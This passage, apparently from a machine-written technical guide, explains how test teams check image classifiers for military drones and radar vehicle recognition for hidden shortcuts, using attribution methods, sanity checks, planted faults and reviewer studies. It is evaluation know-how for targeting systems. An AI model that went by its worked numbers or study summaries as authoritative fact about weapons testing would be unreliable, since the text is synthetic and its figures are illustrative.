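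In a test with a planted shortcut, the researchers put a coloured dot at one corner of every fire hydrant's box and trained a detector on the altered pictures. Its accuracy on hydrants in normal pictures fell by about 11%. When the researchers moved the dot onto empty background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot. They also aligned and averaged the maps for every detected hydrant, which showed a clear hot spot in the corner. Averaging could help in military testing, since an influence that is faint in each picture may stand out over several hundred pictures of launchers. It works best when the shortcut is always in the same place relative to the object, as the dot was, and could blur away patches of sand that vary from picture to picture.

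### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which also hides parts of the picture but fits a formula to the results. The software divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random sets of them, and records the model's score each time. It then looks for the formula

g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

where z is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. It chooses the weights w that minimise

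sum over all altered pictures of exp(−D²/σ²) × (model's score − g)²

Here D is the distance between the altered picture and the original, so pictures with only a small part hidden count most. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly a picture's influence falls as D grows. LIME also limits the number of patches in the formula so that a person can understand it.

A hot patch raises the score when it is visible, at least in pictures close to the original. The choice of σ can change the result. For the eight scores in the table, a formula with a constant term gives weights of 5 for the target, 1.5 for the shadow and 3.5 for the clutter if all eight pictures count equally. The weights are 6, 2 and 4 if only the full picture and those missing a single region count. Neither set is wrong, but a tester who compares two models should use the same settings for both.

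LIME scores individual patches of an image, so it can't attribute a decision to a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". A classifier that relied on the colour cast of one camera would cause the same problem, and RISE would be no better at detecting that reliance. Testers would have to change the colours of the whole picture instead.

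Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had training in machine learning and the shortcut was crude, so a test team should expect harder cases.

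The researchers also tested text classifiers. One that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism got 94% right on its test set, partly by using words from the message headers, such as "Posting". Another version, trained without many of these words, got 88.6% right on the same test. On newly collected web pages, the first classifier got 57.3% right and the second 69%, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse one. People with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the better one after seeing explanations for six documents. A model that filters intelligence reports could have a similar flaw if it learned to recognise a report's format instead of its subject.

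### Shapley values

Hiding one region at a time can count part of the score twice. In the table, hiding the target lowers the score by 6, hiding the shadow lowers it by 2, and hiding the clutter lowers it by 4. These drops add up to 12, though the whole picture scores only 10. The target and the clutter are worth 4 and 3 separately but 8 together. Hiding either one loses the extra point, so that point is counted twice. The same happens with the target and the shadow.

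Shapley values, which come from game theory, share out these extra points. Imagine uncovering the regions one by one and crediting each with the amount it adds to the score. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders:

| Order of uncovering | Target adds | Shadow adds | Clutter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, shadow, clutter | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Target, clutter, shadow | 4 | 2 | 4 |
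| Shadow, target, clutter | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Shadow, clutter, target | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Clutter, target, shadow | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Clutter, shadow, target | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For a region i among n regions, it is

Shapley value of i = sum over every set S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [score(S with i) − score(S)]

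where s is the number of regions in S. For the clutter, this is ⅓ × (3 − 0) + ⅙ × (8 − 4) + ⅙ × (4 − 1) + ⅓ × (10 − 6) = 1 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 1.33 = 3.5.

The three values add up to 10, so the ground clutter accounts for 35% of the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: the values add up to the output, a missing input gets a value of zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes to make more use of it. That is a good reason to use Shapley values when a team wants to report shares. Researchers have calculated such shares for radar images of vehicles.

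To judge how the clutter affects decisions, the team has to compare the scores with the threshold above which the drone reports a launcher. With a threshold of 7, hiding the clutter lowers this picture's score from 10 to 6, so the drone misses the launcher. With a threshold of 5, the drone still reports it. The 35% doesn't mean that the classifier will be wrong 35% of the time on other ground.

To leave an input out, common software keeps the finished model and replaces the input with a baseline, such as an average value or a plain grey patch. The Department of Defense guidebook instead describes retraining the model without that input. Lundberg and Lee describe both approaches. A model retrained without shadows may learn to use the vehicle's outline instead, so retraining measures how much the shadow adds to what the rest of the data can provide. Replacing the shadow with a baseline measures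 how much the finished model uses it, which is usually what matters for a model about to go on a drone.

The baseline can distort the result. If the software paints hidden regions black, hiding a shadow changes very little because it is already nearly black, so the shadow gets almost no credit, however much the classifier relies on it. A light patch could have the opposite effect and look like a new object. A careful team would repeat the calculation with two or three baselines and be suspicious of any region whose share changes a lot.

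Even without retraining, a picture with 50 patches has too many combinations of patches to try them all. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a formula like LIME's, weighting the combinations so that the results approximate Shapley values. Like LIME, it needs only the model's scores.

### The Pentagon's tools

The Pentagon has paid for much of this work. Its research agency, DARPA, planned a program on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The program's goal was to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems, according to a review by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). The program partly funded RISE and D-RISE and produced the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), a free collection of software.

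XAITK is now part of JATIC, a set of AI testing tools funded by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to *CDAO JATIC*, a web page by XAITK's developer, Kitware. JATIC also includes Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which degrades images in controlled ways to imitate poor conditions or a different sensor.

XAITK's image software uses masking methods, including RISE and D-RISE, but not Grad-CAM. XAITK's *Concepts of Saliency and Explainability in AI* calls masking methods black-box because they use only a model's inputs and outputs, and recommends them for testers who can't see inside a model for contractual or security reasons. White-box methods such as Grad-CAM are faster and use the model's actual computation, but testers may have to adapt them to each new type of model.

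*Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) uses the toolkit to compare two detectors trained on VisDrone, a public collection of about 10,000 drone images. The detectors' accuracy scores were fairly close, at 30.8 and 25.9 out of 100. In the sample heat maps, the better detector relied more on pedestrians' heads and feet, and the other more on their torsos. This suggests a test that the scores alone would not, which is to check whether the better detector loses its lead when a wall hides people's legs. Hu and colleagues looked at only a few sample images, and they warn that heat maps can mislead and may not reflect what a model does.

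### A drone-image notebook

The two toolkits work together in notebooks, which are documents that combine code with commentary and results. One notebook from the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) uses 25 VisDrone images and a detector trained on VisDrone. It blurs the images at five levels, from no blur to very heavy blur. Separately, it adds salt noise, which turns random pixels white, at five levels from none to half of all pixels.

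At each step, the notebook measures the detector's accuracy over all 25 images. It then runs D-RISE with 150 masks per image and checks how much the hottest area overlaps the object's true box. Ten sets of 25 images with 150 masks each come to 37,500 model runs. The published copy of the notebook stopped running because of a conflict between software versions, so it has the developers' commentary but no charts or figures.

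According to the commentary, accuracy over the whole set fell sharply as either kind of degradation increased. The developers then followed one large foreground object in a single image. Blur hardly reduced the detector's confidence in the object, and the heat gathered more tightly on it. A little salt noise cut the confidence sharply, and the heat moved to areas with pedestrians. With more noise, the heat moved back to the object because the noise had hidden most of the background. At the highest noise level, the detector found nothing.

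A tester could use the accuracy curves to see how much noise the detector can tolerate and compare that with the noise of the real camera. Detection of the example object held up under blur even though average accuracy fell, which the developers attribute partly to the object's size. Small vehicles probably account for much of the fall, so the team should measure accuracy on them separately. The heat on pedestrians may mean that slight noise makes the detector confuse a vehicle with people nearby. To test this, the team could add the same noise to pictures of similar vehicles with and without people around them.

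But the team should first check that the heat really moved. *XAITK Tutorial*, a guide from the testing package checkmaite, compares a map of a person made with 200 masks to one made with 1,000, which has much less random heat. With only 150 masks, some movement between steps could be due to chance. Running the undegraded image again with different random masks would show how much the map moves when the image stays the same.

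The notebook's code also seems to set the baseline incorrectly. checkmaite recommends filling hidden areas with the dataset's average colour. The notebook starts with an average of about 95 on a scale from 0 to 255, but multiplies it by 255 again. The result is too large for an eight-bit number and wraps round to about 161, a noticeably lighter grey. This may not have changed the maps much, but a team that copies the notebook should correct it.

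A similar NRTK notebook for satellite images shows why testers should keep the label fixed. As noise increased, the classifier changed its answer for one image from "industrial" to "residential", and the heat moved from the edges of the image to the centre. The software draws each map for a particular label, so the later map explains "residential" and can't be compared with the earlier map for "industrial". A team studying launchers should draw the "launcher" map at every step, even after the classifier stops giving that answer.

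### Cost and choice of pictures

checkmaite suggests 1,000 masks or more for a reasonable map. Each mask needs one run of the model, so 200 pictures need 200,000 runs. At 50 runs a second that takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. Repeating the work at five levels of noise would take about five and a half hours. People's time can cost more than the computer's. If a tester spends three minutes on each map, 200 maps take ten hours.

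Mapping small objects takes more computation. Suppose a launcher is 30 pixels long in a picture 1,000 pixels wide. Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is about 143 pixels wide, so most masks hide or show the launcher together with the sand around it, and the map can't separate the two. To separate them, the team would need a grid of about 33 by 33 and many more masks. For the drone's high-altitude pictures, it may be less work to outline the vehicle, its shadow and the ground by hand, then run the model on all eight combinations of hiding and showing them.

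The team can't explain the model's decision on every picture, so it has to choose which ones to examine. checkmaite's guidance is to pick interesting ones, such as those on which two models disagree. Ribeiro and colleagues automate the choice with a procedure that explains many examples, then selects a few that together cover as many of the important features as possible. This suits text, where the same word appears in many documents. With pictures, the software would also have to recognise that patches of sand in two different pictures are the same feature, a problem the researchers left open.

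The list of suspected failures is a better starting point. To check whether the classifier relies on desert ground, the team could make heatmaps for 50 launchers that it found in desert, 50 that it found elsewhere, 50 that it missed, and 50 false alarms. The correct answers matter as much as the mistakes because they may come from a shortcut. The team should choose the pictures at random within each group, since picking the most striking ones wouldn't show how common a pattern is. Even with random selection, if none of 50 heatmaps highlights the ground, the pattern could still occur in up to about 6% of such pictures, by the same 3/n rule that applies to trials with no failures.

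### What to write down

A tester should record a suspected cause that someone can test, not a verdict. "The model looks at the ground" is too vague to check, and "the model is unsafe in forests" goes well beyond what a heat map can show. A more useful entry for the drone might read:

> In 31 of 50 correctly labelled desert launchers, the ground outside the vehicle and its shadow accounted for more than a third of the launcher score. The suspected cause is that the classifier treats desert ground as evidence of a launcher, but tyre tracks near the vehicle or the grey fill could also explain the result. The test would show the classifier the same 50 launchers on forest ground, with and without tracks, and a drop in recall of more than ten percentage points would count as a fault.

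The entry should also give the model version, the picture numbers, the label explained, and the method and its settings, including the number of masks, the grid size, the baseline and the random seed. Without these details, another tester can't reproduce the map, and after the model is next retrained, nobody can tell whether a different map comes from the new model or from different settings.

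## Checking the explanation and the person reading it

Suppose a tester looks at heat maps for 50 pictures of launchers and finds the heat on the vehicle in nearly all of them. The tester concludes that the drone's classifier doesn't rely on the desert ground. This conclusion could be wrong because the maps don't reflect what the classifier computes, or because the maps are accurate and the tester has misread them. A team needs to check for each risk separately, since ruling out one doesn't rule out the other.

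### Randomising the model's weights

One test of faithfulness is to replace the model's parameters, or weights, with random numbers and see whether the map changes. If the map stays much the same, it can't reflect what the model learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They illustrate it with a two-input model, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation, as it should.

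On real networks, the researchers randomised the weights cumulatively, layer after layer, and also in single layers with the rest unchanged. They also trained a model on the same pictures with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways, including rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

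Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or its training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back through the network. Its crisp maps tend to trace the outlines of objects. In a picture of a launcher on flat sand, the launcher has the strongest outlines, so the map could highlight it even if the classifier relied entirely on the sand. Plain Grad-CAM leaves out the guided step, so a team should test it separately.

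Later work made the result for guided backpropagation less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the pictures and the task. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed when the researchers used pictures they had built with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A team should therefore include pictures in which the vehicle and the suspected shortcut are far apart. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the weight and label tests to object detectors.

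The weight test takes only a few minutes on 50 pictures, but the team needs access to the model's weights. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong places.

### Deleting the hottest areas and changing the baseline

In a deletion test, software removes the areas with the highest attribution first and records how quickly the model's score falls. If the attribution map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed a test of this kind along with RISE, their random masking method.

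The launcher picture in the earlier table scored 10 with everything visible. A map that ranks the target first, the clutter second and the shadow last gives scores of 10, 4, 1 and 0 as the regions are deleted in that order, an average of 3.75. A map that ranks the clutter above the target gives 10, 6, 1 and 0, an average of 4.25. Deleting the regions in random order gives 4.67 on average. A lower average is better, so both maps beat chance and the first is better than the second.

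A picture with a grey hole in it looks unlike anything in the training set, so the score may fall because of the hole itself. The test also favours masking methods if the testers use the same grey to make the map and to delete the regions. A team can reduce both problems by repeating the deletion with a different fill, such as a blurred copy of the picture. It should also compare the map with a simple baseline, such as a map that highlights the centre of every picture. If the method's map does no better than the baseline, the team has little reason to use it.

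Testers should also vary the baseline, as they would for Shapley values. Integrated Gradients, another common attribution method, is sensitive to the same choice:

attribution of a pixel = (pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient between baseline and picture

The average covers a series of pictures that change gradually from the baseline to the real picture. With an all-black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it.

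### Planting a shortcut

The most convincing test of an explainability method is to use it on a model with a known fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added an irrelevant signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures in one category.

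They then checked whether the models had learned the shortcut. They took pictures that a model had put in other categories, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to the category associated with that signal. They treated a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three signals. Without this check, a tester might blame the explanation method for missing a shortcut that the model never learned.

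For a faulty model and a tagged picture, the ideal map has all its heat on the tag. The researchers measured how closely each real map resembled this ideal. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the average results for models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays:

| Method | Tag, faulty model | Tag, clean model | Blur, faulty model |
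|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Guided backpropagation was the best method for finding a tag in the faulty models, but it also put the most heat on the tag when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for clean models (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71), so a tester could have learned nothing from the heat on the tag. A team would miss both problems if it tried these methods only on faulty models.

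None of the four methods handled blur well. Heat maps are a poor way to rule out a model's reliance on haze, focus or anything else without a clear outline.

A supplier can also make a model's explanations look innocent, because explanations of this kind are easy to manipulate.

### The impossibility result

A method can pass these tests and still not answer the tester's question. Usually the tester wants to know how the model's output would change if some feature, such as the brightness of the ground, were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that certain attributions can't reliably answer this for flexible models such as neural networks. Their result covers every method with two properties:

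- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's score for the picture minus its average score on the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often see as strengths because they let a team report shares that add up.

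An example with a single feature shows where the problem comes from. Suppose only the ground's brightness varies. It is 180 in the picture and 95 in the baseline, and the tester wants to know how the launcher score behaves between 160 and 200. With one feature, completeness forces the attribution to be the score at 180 minus the score at 95. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Score at 95 (baseline) | Score at 160 | Score at 180 (picture) | Score at 200 | Attribution |
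|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but only B reacts to brightness in the range the tester cares about. Models A and C behave identically in that range but have different attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any attribution and any behaviour within the range, some model has both.

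Now suppose a tester uses any fixed rule to read the attribution, such as "flag the model if the figure is above 1". Let sensitivity be the worst-case chance that the rule flags a model that reacts to the feature, and specificity the worst-case chance that it clears a model that doesn't. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. So no rule can promise to do better than guessing.

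The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest, such as 95 here, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way inside the range while varying freely outside it. Ordinary neural networks usually meet the second condition.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on real networks. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, while military testers usually hide whole regions. The image results may therefore not apply to military tests, though the researchers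 also extended the theorem to groups of features.

There are ways around the result. Gradients are reliable for a small enough change, and all the usual methods work on a linear model, which just multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For other models, the tester can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes. If a model's output can't change faster than L per unit of input, and the tester wants to find a reaction of at least ε within a distance δ, then n random tries find it with a probability of at least

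1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. For ten features at once, the researchers estimate roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so it helps to start with a short list of suspect features, which attributions can still help to draw up.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features, meaning features that tend to occur together, can be faithful, stable and complete. This is because training can produce several equally good models that rely on different features. In the drone's data, desert ground often accompanies the outline of a launcher. One training run might produce a classifier that relies mainly on the sand, and the next might produce one that relies mainly on the outline, with the same test score. Any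 ranking that stays the same for both classifiers is wrong about at least one of them. This is another reason to explain the exact version that will be deployed on the drone.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Far fewer studies examine the person reading the map. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), from the US defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 used terms that suggested a test with people, and only 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, had run one. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some trials, but even if it missed nine out of ten, the share would be only 7%.

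Some of the 128 trials were weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many used students instead of the pilots, doctors or security experts who would use the system. Many only asked people whether they found the method explainable, and a tester could say yes while still missing every fault.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found a similar imbalance in a 2025 review of research on recommendation systems. Researchers strongly favoured checking that a system met its specifications over checking that it worked as intended in the real world. They used five kinds of evaluation: case studies, comparisons with other systems, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. They also described explainability inconsistently and did not clearly distinguish it from interpretability. Recommendation systems are very different from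 targeting systems, and CSET says that other fields need further study. But a military team could easily make the same mistake by approving a heat-map tool because the software runs correctly, without checking whether it helps analysts find faults.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

In the husky and wolf trial described earlier, most students spotted the snow once they saw LIME's explanations. Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know why other trials had been less successful, and suspected that explanations work mainly when people already know what to look for.

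They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant assessed models that identified dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: SmoothGrad maps, a concept test (which measures how much a model uses an idea that the tester names), or a ranking of the training pictures that most influenced the answer. These were the median ratings:

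| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-picture ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty models without a warning, and only the people who saw the concept test did so when warned. The researchers conclude that the methods are ineffective when nobody suspects the shortcut. That seems slightly too harsh, since SmoothGrad and the concept test both lowered the typical rating of a faulty model from 4 to 3 even without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a neutral rating is unlikely to prevent a faulty classifier from being deployed on a drone.

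The researchers also compared maps by computer, using pictures that did not contain the planted signal, and concluded that these maps would not alert a tester to a tag or a stripe. Similarly, if the classifier relies on desert ground and the tester looks only at forest pictures, the maps have no desert to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues advise testers to use pictures that contain the suspected signal, and to explain the category it is likely to favour. For the drone, that means using desert pictures and making maps for the "launcher" category.

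Another group soon disputed the general conclusion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal an unknown shortcut, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. The 2026 audio study described earlier is also somewhat encouraging, since its method identified most of the sounds the models had learned as shortcuts. A team can't assume its own method will do as well, so it needs to test the method on people who don't already know what the shortcut is.

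### After-action review for AI

A set routine may help testers as much as a better explanation map. The US Army developed the after-action review to assess human decisions. After an exercise, a facilitator leads the team through what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. Mai, Khanna and Dodge adapted the review for AI because people who assess an AI system without a rigorous process may reach very different conclusions about it.

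Their version, AAR/AI, has seven steps. The facilitator defines the setting and explains what the AI is trying to achieve. Then, for each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the assessor records what happened, why it happened and what to learn from it. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the routine helps people find faults. The AI agent in the study played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two sides buy troops that march down two lanes and attack the enemy's bases. The agent chose its moves by predicting how the game would develop, and the explanation showed part of its tree of predictions.

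The researchers picked ten errors in these predictions. For example, the agent predicted two "immortals" (a type of soldier) from a single building that could make only one per round. Most of the 65 participants were students, all had at least ten hours' experience of such games, and none had taken a course in AI. Everyone saw the same explanations. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to AAR/AI and left the other 32 to search however they liked.

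| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

The AAR/AI group did better on all ten faults. The share of correct reports also rose, although people who are told to report more problems usually raise more false alarms too. The routine probably does not fully explain the difference, because the group also spent significantly more time on the task and could label the problems they found. Labels that described a pattern, such as "bad prediction", were associated with higher scores.

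Even with AAR/AI, the average participant missed more than three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had exaggerated some of them to make them easier to notice. The share of correct reports was low partly because people often reported the same fault more than once and got credit for it only once. Sessions lasted two hours, which Khanna and colleagues think was too short. The trial also had no group without explanations, so it measured the benefit of the routine, not of the explanations.

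A team could adapt the routine to the drone's classifier. The facilitator would explain the classifier's task and show the testers one picture at a time. Each tester would write down the correct label and a guess at the classifier's answer, then see the answer and the heat map and write down what probably caused that answer. After 50 pictures, the testers would look for patterns in their notes. Writing the guess first makes it harder for a tester to decide afterwards that the map looked right all along.

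### Relying too much on explained advice

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. In one trial it describes, people trusted the AI more when its confidence scores were higher. Such trust would have been dangerous with the Air Force's experimental targeting program, whose confidence stayed high while most of its answers were wrong.

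To measure over-reliance, researchers ask people to make a decision, show them the AI's advice, and let them change their answer. Suppose an analyst labels 100 drone pictures this way. In 20 cases the analyst is wrong at first and the classifier is right, and the analyst switches to the correct label in 15 of them (75%). In another 10 cases the analyst is right at first and the classifier is wrong, and the analyst keeps the correct label in only 4 (40%). The advice corrects 15 labels and spoils 6, so it raises the analyst's accuracy by nine percentage points. A team that measured only accuracy would miss that the analyst gave up most of the correct labels the classifier disagreed with.

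*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used measures like these to compare ways of presenting explanations. The explanations improved people's understanding and trust, which partly accounted for an increase in over-reliance. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept good advice, but also more likely to abandon their own correct answers. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied the same measures to operators who used an AI system to detect cyberattacks on drones.

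Soldiers may react differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a target identification task. Each cadet made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to over-reliance and judged better when to trust the algorithm. This may be because West Point teaches cadets about AI, but the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the trial tested advice without explanations.

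The largest recent military trial, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite problem. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. They tended to distrust the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Explanations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Less distrust means better decisions if the recommendations are sound, but it could mean more wrongful strikes if the system has an undiscovered shortcut. To tell which is happening, a test team would need to include some recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many people reject them.

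Good overall performance can make mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more over-reliance errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A tester who has looked at 200 sensible heat maps may pay little attention to the next one.

### Testing the method and the reviewers together

Before using an explanation method on the real classifier, a team can try it on copies with known faults. Suppose the drone team trains twelve copies and plants shortcuts in six of them. These are like the shortcuts on its list of suspicions, such as a particular shade of ground, a sensor mark in one corner, or haze. The team adds each signal to new pictures to confirm that the faulty copies react to it and the clean ones don't. It also runs the weight, deletion and baseline tests on each explanation method and drops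 any that fails badly.

This requires the training pictures and the training program, so the contract has to provide for them. A team without them could train a small model on public aerial pictures instead. The results would be weaker evidence about the real classifier but would still show whether the reviewers can use the maps.

Five reviewers then examine all twelve copies, following a routine such as AAR/AI. They don't know how many copies are faulty, and they don't talk to each other until they have handed in their answers, because one confident reviewer could sway the rest. A comparison group should do the same work without heat maps, so that the team can tell how much the maps help.

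Five reviewers and twelve copies make 60 judgements. The results might look like this:

| | Faulty copies | Clean copies |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports a fault | 18 | 9 |
| Reviewer reports no fault | 12 | 21 |

The reviewers caught the fault in 18 of 30 judgements (60%) and raised a false alarm in 9 of 30 (30%). A reviewer gets credit only for naming the planted shortcut, because a developer can't act on a vague feeling that something is wrong.

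The team can use these rates to estimate how far to trust a reviewer's report. Suppose it has 100 suspicions about real models, and 25 of them are correct. A reviewer would report 15 of the 25 real faults and raise about 22 false alarms on the other 75, so only about 40% of the reported faults would be real. Of the 62 or so suspicions the reviewer cleared, 10 would be real faults, or about 16%. The team would therefore still need to test a suspicion directly, whether the reviewer reported it or cleared it.

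Combining the reviewers' answers can help. If their errors were independent, the team would get these results from different rules:

| Rule for reporting a fault | Faulty models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five reviewers reports it | 99% | 83% |
| At least three of five report it | 68% | 16% |

In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same difficult faults, so the benefit would be smaller. The better rule depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a missed fault could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle and a direct test takes an afternoon, the team should follow up every report, even one from a single reviewer.

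The team should keep separate records for each kind of fault, because a method that finds corner marks well may never find haze. Six faulty copies are too few to estimate rates precisely, so it makes sense to keep adding to the records. One way is to occasionally plant a fault in the reviewers' real work, which also shows whether they are still paying attention.

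## Confirming a shortcut: radar recognition of vehicles

Networks that identify vehicles in radar images may partly be identifying the grass the vehicles stood on, a suspicion similar to the one about the drone's classifier and desert ground. Researchers have followed this suspected shortcut for more than twenty years, first warning about it and later measuring directly how much it harms recognition.

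### What a radar image shows

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes, which gives it the sharpness of a much larger antenna. It works at night and in nearly all weather, so armed forces can use it when cameras are useless. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts its history of the field in 1978, when the first satellite with such a radar went into orbit.

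Each pixel in a radar image records the strength of an echo. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow on the far side where it blocks the pulses. Clutter, the radar return from the ground and plants, surrounds both. The image has no colour, and an untrained person can't tell one vehicle type from another. Heat maps are harder to check on these images than on photographs, because a reviewer may not know whether a highlighted bright point belongs to a turret or a bush.

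The image also changes with the radar's position. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points. On flat ground, the length of a shadow is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of this angle. A vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a shadow of 9.3 metres at 15 degrees but only 1.4 metres at 60 degrees. The direction the vehicle faces matters too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, point out that a T-72 tank's gun barrel shows up best when the radar views it from the side. Strong clutter from the ground also alters nearby bright points in the vehicle's image.

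### How grass came to identify vehicles

More than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). MSTAR is a set of radar images that two US military research agencies released in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle: two tanks, four armoured troop carriers and scout cars, a self-propelled gun, an anti-aircraft vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and then labels 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks label about 99% of these correctly.

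All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but grass varies in height, thickness and water content, which affect how strongly it reflects radar. If each type of vehicle stood on its own patch, a classifier could identify the type from the patch. The training and test images show much the same ground from angles only two degrees apart, so a patch that looks unusually bright in training also looks bright in the test. The collection details that could confirm this explanation are not public.

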